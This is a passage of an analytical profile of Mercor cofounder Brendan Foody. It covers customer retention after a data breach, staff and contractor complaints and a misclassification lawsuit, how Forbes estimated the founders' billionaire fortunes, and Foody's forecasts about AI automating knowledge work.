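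Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. In July Foody told Lazarus that "every frontier lab" had expanded its business with Mercor since the breach. He also said that every member of the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies, was a customer except Tesla. Meta is one of the seven, so by his account it was still, or again, a customer. But according to the headline of Dina's article the following day, Mercor had lost Meta because of the breach. Neither article gives Meta's own position at that time.

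The revenue figures support Foody's main point that customers as a group did not leave. Quinn reports that Mercor added $300 million of annualised revenue in the 60 days after the breach, and the total had doubled to $2 billion by June. Lazarus suggests that the laboratories may have stayed because they had no other supplier for work on this scale, rather than out of loyalty. Sales growth is little indication of how the contractors fared, since they had no comparable bargaining power and the hackers had taken their passport scans.

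### Complaints from staff and contractors

Three former employees told Gazetteer SF, on condition of anonymity, that Foody became more hostile from about October 2025 and expected people at their desks late into the night. They also alleged that he and Jain fired an account manager the day before a bonus of several hundred thousand dollars in cash and shares was due. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that the company bases such decisions on performance and the needs of the business. She said that it tells every candidate about the pace, and added, "That intensity is not for everyone".

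Some of the accounts are better supported than others. Gazetteer SF saw a December 2025 staff survey that included the question "Who on the team do you think lowers the bar?" The story of the bonus comes from former colleagues, because the man involved declined to comment. The remark that Foody "wants to be Elon Musk" is a guess about his motives.

Weak financial controls are easier to establish because Mercor admits part of the account. It fired a young project manager, accusing him of sending relatives hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonus payments. A former employee said the man's father had done most of the project's work, and that the manager often paid contractors through Venmo because Mercor had no payroll system for daily payments. Hagberg said the founders did not know about the practice, but the former employee called it an open secret among early staff. Mercor says it recovered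 the fraudulent payments and that customers lost nothing.

The contractors' complaints concern far more people. The Verge in March 2026 and Wired in May published contractors' accounts of stressful work, poor management and falling pay. Mercor's October 2025 figure of $85 an hour on average doesn't disprove these accounts. A few well-paid specialists can keep an average high while rates for everyone else fall, and an hourly rate doesn't show how many hours of work a contractor can get. Foody and Hiremath had said they left Scale because of similar complaints about it from Mercor's engineers.

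This testimony is not a legal finding, but a class action filed in California in October 2025 could produce one on some of the same issues. The workers accuse Mercor and OpenAI of wilfully misclassifying employees as independent contractors, denying them overtime and meal breaks, and requiring monitoring software on their own computers. They want penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Contrary Research, which described the case as active in 2026, warns that losing it could wipe out Mercor's margin, because the company would owe overtime, payroll taxes and benefits to tens of thousands of people. Foody has used contractors since the student agency he helped to start, through every change in what Mercor sells.

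## The youngest-billionaire coverage and how the fortunes were estimated

At the end of October 2025, when Mercor announced its Series C, Forbes named Foody, Hiremath and Midha, all 22, the world's youngest self-made billionaires. According to KTVU's *From Bay Area high school friends to world's youngest self-made billionaires*, Forbes also called them the youngest self-made tech billionaires ever, since Mark Zuckerberg was 23 when he first appeared on its list in 2008. The previous youngest self-made billionaire was Shayne Coplan, the 27-year-old founder of the prediction market Polymarket, who had held the title for 20 days. Before him, it belonged to Alexandr Wang, 28, the founder of Mercor's rival Scale AI.

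### A stake multiplied by a price

Each founder's estimated fortune is his stake multiplied by Mercor's valuation. GOBankingRates' *These 22-Year-Olds Just Unseated Mark Zuckerberg as the Youngest Self-Made Billionaires* puts each stake at roughly 22%, which is worth $2.2 billion at a $10 billion valuation. At the February 2025 valuation of $2 billion, the same stake was worth $440 million. It passes $1 billion only when the company is worth more than about $4.5 billion.

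Mercor had no funding round between those two valuations, so each founder's fortune rose on paper from less than half a billion dollars to more than two billion in one step. The date they became billionaires therefore depended on when investors agreed a price. If the round had happened a few months earlier or later, the headlines could have given a different age even though the business was the same.

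By November 2026, the estimate of each founder's fortune had nearly doubled to $4.2 billion. Ramesh (2026), in *Indian American Mercor founders see fortunes double to $4.2 billion*, reports that each founder owns 21% of a company valued at $20 billion. EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026) attributes both the stake and the $4.2 billion estimate to Forbes. In July, when Mercor was still trying to raise $500 million, the forecast was slightly higher, at $4.3 billion each, according to Nieva (2026), in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd*.

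Dilution can explain the difference, because issuing new shares shrinks existing shareholders' percentages. Selling $500 million of new shares at a $20 billion valuation would have cut a 22% stake to 21.45%, worth $4.29 billion. Mercor instead raised $750 million, which would cut the stake to 21.2%, worth about $4.2 billion. This assumes the whole round was new shares, but employees sold some of their existing shares in it. The founders' stakes fell by about as much as this dilution would cause, so the figures give no sign that any of them sold a large holding.

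Forbes's totals equal the stake times the valuation, so it apparently applies no discount for Mercor being private. In August, before the new round, Fortune (2026) gave a range of $1.9 billion to $2.2 billion. The lower figure would fit a discount of about 14% or a smaller stake.

### What the figure leaves out

Foody couldn't spend the $4.2 billion at which his fortune was estimated, because Mercor's shares don't trade on a stock exchange. To sell them, he would have to find private buyers and would probably need the company's consent. Investors in the November round bought at most 3.75% of Mercor, and each founder owns more than five times that. If a founder tried to sell his whole stake at once, buyers would want a lower price and would ask why he was leaving.

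Those few investors also set the price for the whole company. EconoTimes, citing Gulf News, reports that they included Benchmark, General Catalyst, Nvidia and Salesforce. Benchmark and General Catalyst already owned Mercor shares, which a higher price makes more valuable on paper. Nvidia is also a customer, since Mercor helps it develop its open-source models, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor*. The investors' purchase shows only what a handful of buyers would pay for a small part of the company, although they had good reason not to overpay because they were risking their own money.

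Investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before the founders receive anything if the company is sold cheaply. Mercor has raised about $1.2 billion. If its investors hold this right on the full amount, a sale for $1.2 billion would leave the founders with little or nothing, although 21% of the price would be about $250 million. The right would matter much only if Mercor's value collapsed, because at $20 billion investors would do better by taking their share of the proceeds. Still, Forbes values a founder's ordinary share as highly as an investor's preferred one.

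If Foody sold his stake, he would keep less than $2.8 billion after tax. His shares cost him very little, so almost all the proceeds would count as a gain, and federal and Californian taxes can together take more than a third of a gain that large. He told Forbes after the October 2025 round that the wealth, which is mainly in Mercor shares, felt "very surreal".

### Who holds the title

In two headlines, Fortune gave the title of youngest self-made billionaire to Foody alone. Roytburg's profile of 12 November 2025 is headlined "Meet the world's youngest self-made billionaire", although Roytburg writes that Mercor's valuation made all three founders the youngest. Less than three weeks later, in *The world's youngest self-made billionaire hasn't taken a day off*, Roytburg and Coacci (2025) described Foody as one of a trio of 22-year-olds, all younger than Zuckerberg was.

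Midha is the youngest of the three founders by roughly two months, according to The American Bazaar, and telecomlive's *Who is Surya Midha?* names him as the youngest self-made billionaire on Forbes's 2026 list. Foody can claim that title only jointly, as one of three founders who were the same age in years. STVP, Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, accurately calls them the world's "three youngest". Some Indian coverage leaves Foody out of the headline. Hindustan Times' *2 Indian-American billionaires double fortunes as AI startup Mercor hits $20 billion* (2026) leads with Hiremath and Midha, though it reports the same $4.2 billion fortune for Foody.

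Before the youngest-billionaire coverage, Foody had been called the youngest founder of a unicorn, a private company worth at least $1 billion. Cowen used that title on Conversations with Tyler, in an episode recorded on 16 October 2025. It is much easier to reach than a personal fortune of that size. Mercor was already a unicorn by that February, when each founder's stake was worth less than $500 million.

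The word "self-made" matters because, as GOBankingRates points out, there are younger billionaires than the Mercor founders. Forbes uses it for fortunes that people did not inherit. Patrika's *Youngest Billionaires* (2026) reports that Forbes's 2026 list had a record 35 billionaires under 30, of whom only 12 had made their own money, so the qualifier excludes the other 23. The label doesn't mean that the founders started without advantages, since all three had attended a private high school and a leading university.

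The comparison with Zuckerberg was slightly inexact at first. Forbes compared the founders' ages at the time of an estimate made just after a funding round with Zuckerberg's age when he appeared on an annual list, and a person can become a billionaire months before that list comes out. The 2026 list resolved this because the founders were still 22 when they appeared on it. Telecomlive reports that no self-made billionaire had ever joined the list so young.

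Fortune reported in August 2026 that the Mercor founders were still the youngest self-made billionaires, although Fortune (2025) had counted 11 new ones under 30 in about three months, eight of them through AI. In September 2026, Patrika linked the six youngest self-made billionaires to two companies, Mercor and the coding tool Cursor. Corriere del Ticino's *Mercor, i tre amici che hanno battuto a 22 anni il record* (2026) still called the founders the youngest on 21 November. They are now 23, so a new billionaire of 22 would replace them as the youngest in the world, but would break the record only if younger than Midha was in October 2025.

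### How the profiles told the story

Both Fortune profiles present Foody as a young man who can't stop working. Roytburg begins with the finals Foody skipped at Georgetown and says he thinks about Mercor even at dinner with his parents. Roytburg and Coacci quote him: "I’ve worked every day for the last three years". They add that his meetings in a long week can feel like 40 hours, and that he prefers days with few meetings, when he can write and think. He believes people burn out more from hard work that doesn't seem to lead anywhere than from the hours themselves.

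Three years before November 2025, Foody was still at Georgetown and had not yet won the BIG EAST prize for Seros. He was probably rounding up, or counting all his businesses.

Foody takes no days off, which the profiles treat as a personal trait, and he asks something similar of his staff. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor's customer-facing employees must work six days a week, though they can work from home on Saturdays. His explanation of why he doesn't burn out may not apply to them, because a founder who owns a fifth of the company gets a very different return on a sixth day of work than a salaried employee does.

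Neither profile also quotes anyone but Foody, apart from a Mercor slogan in Roytburg's article. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) is much less admiring, and describes the founders as dropouts who "never held real jobs" and who now recruit professionals to train AI to do theirs. The remark is slightly unfair to Foody, who had been running businesses since middle school, but he has little experience as an employee whom someone else can replace.

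### Foody on AI and jobs

Foody told Roytburg that "maybe two-thirds" of knowledge work would be automated, and that this would free people to cure cancer and go to Mars. He accepted that there would be short-term job losses, but thought it was easy to slip into a "Luddite mindset" and treat higher productivity as a bad thing. His example was farming, where about 75% of Americans once worked and about 1% do now, a change that freed the rest for other work.

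The farming figures are roughly right, but the change took about two centuries, and much of it happened between generations, as farmers' children took other jobs. Foody expects the labour market to change radically "over the next decade", which would be well within the career of a 40-year-old lawyer. The comparison supports his view that an economy can find new uses for people. It is much less reassuring for the people who lose their jobs, and he offered Roytburg no plan for them beyond being "thoughtful about what comes next".

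A few weeks earlier, he had written in a company blog that KTVU quotes that human insight would "guide AI, not compete with it". This is hard to reconcile with automating two-thirds of knowledge work, unless guiding AI takes up most of the time that the automation frees.

On 4 October 2026, CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast a 13-minute segment on people who do the kind of work Mercor sells. CBS News' *Will AI take your job?* (2026) gives its title as "Humans are teaching AI how to do their jobs". An AI copy of the correspondent, Jon Wertheim, introduced the segment before Wertheim himself appeared. He said that American companies had cited AI more often than any other reason for layoffs that year, according to CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* (2026). Companies may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales or earlier overhiring, so this is better evidence of what they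 tell the public than of how many jobs AI has replaced.

Newsroom America's *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026), a summary of the programme's newsletter, reports that Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, and others warn that unemployment could triple within a decade on the current course. Starting from 4 or 5%, it would reach 12 to 15%. Unnamed tech founders replied that no jobs would be lost and that people would work alongside AI as they do with cash machines and washing machines. Foody is more candid in the Fortune profile and expects job losses. He and Acemoglu disagree mainly about how long the losses will last and how many people they will affect.

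Other critics doubt that AI can learn the work at all. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*, contrasts Foody with the head of JPMorgan, who expects emotional intelligence and critical thinking to survive automation. In a CNN report carried by ABC17 News, a doctor made a similar point about the "gut feeling" that comes from years of sitting with patients. Foody partly agrees, telling CNN that not everything can be taught and that subjective tasks are harder for AI. But this objection is weaker than Acemoglu's, because AI could eliminate many jobs without learning to do everything a good doctor does.

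Foody's main answer on jobs is that training AI will itself become a large occupation. He told Roytburg that it could employ millions of people, and told Advisor Perspectives that Mercor would increase its roughly 30,000 contractors "by many orders of magnitude". He can't have meant "many" literally, since an increase of two orders of magnitude would make three million contractors and five would make three billion, most of the world's workforce.

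A contractor who teaches a model well may leave less for the next contractor to teach. 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her work to ChatGPT before Mercor hired her to train a model. Her first project stopped after two days. Foody takes the opposite view in the Series D announcement, arguing that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve and that every job will need its own AI agents. Mercor's sales have risen steeply as models improved. This supports his view so far, but it doesn't show what will happen once models can do most of the tasks that experts now set them.

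Foody has an obvious commercial interest in this forecast. Mercor earns money when companies automate work and experts sign up to help them, so he benefits if customers believe in the automation and contractors believe in the new jobs. His view is still worth hearing because he sees what AI developers are buying before most economists do.

Judging by Mercor's own figures, the new occupation is still far from a million full-time jobs. Mercor reached $2 billion of annualised revenue in June 2026, and 60 to 70% of revenue goes to contractors, which would be $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion a year. At the average of $85 an hour it reported in October 2025, that would pay for about 14 to 16 million hours of work, or between 7,000 and 8,000 full-time jobs. If average pay has since halved, the total would still be only about 16,000. The number of people is larger, because many contractors want part-time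 work. But a million full-time jobs at $85 an hour would cost Mercor's customers $170 billion a year in pay alone.
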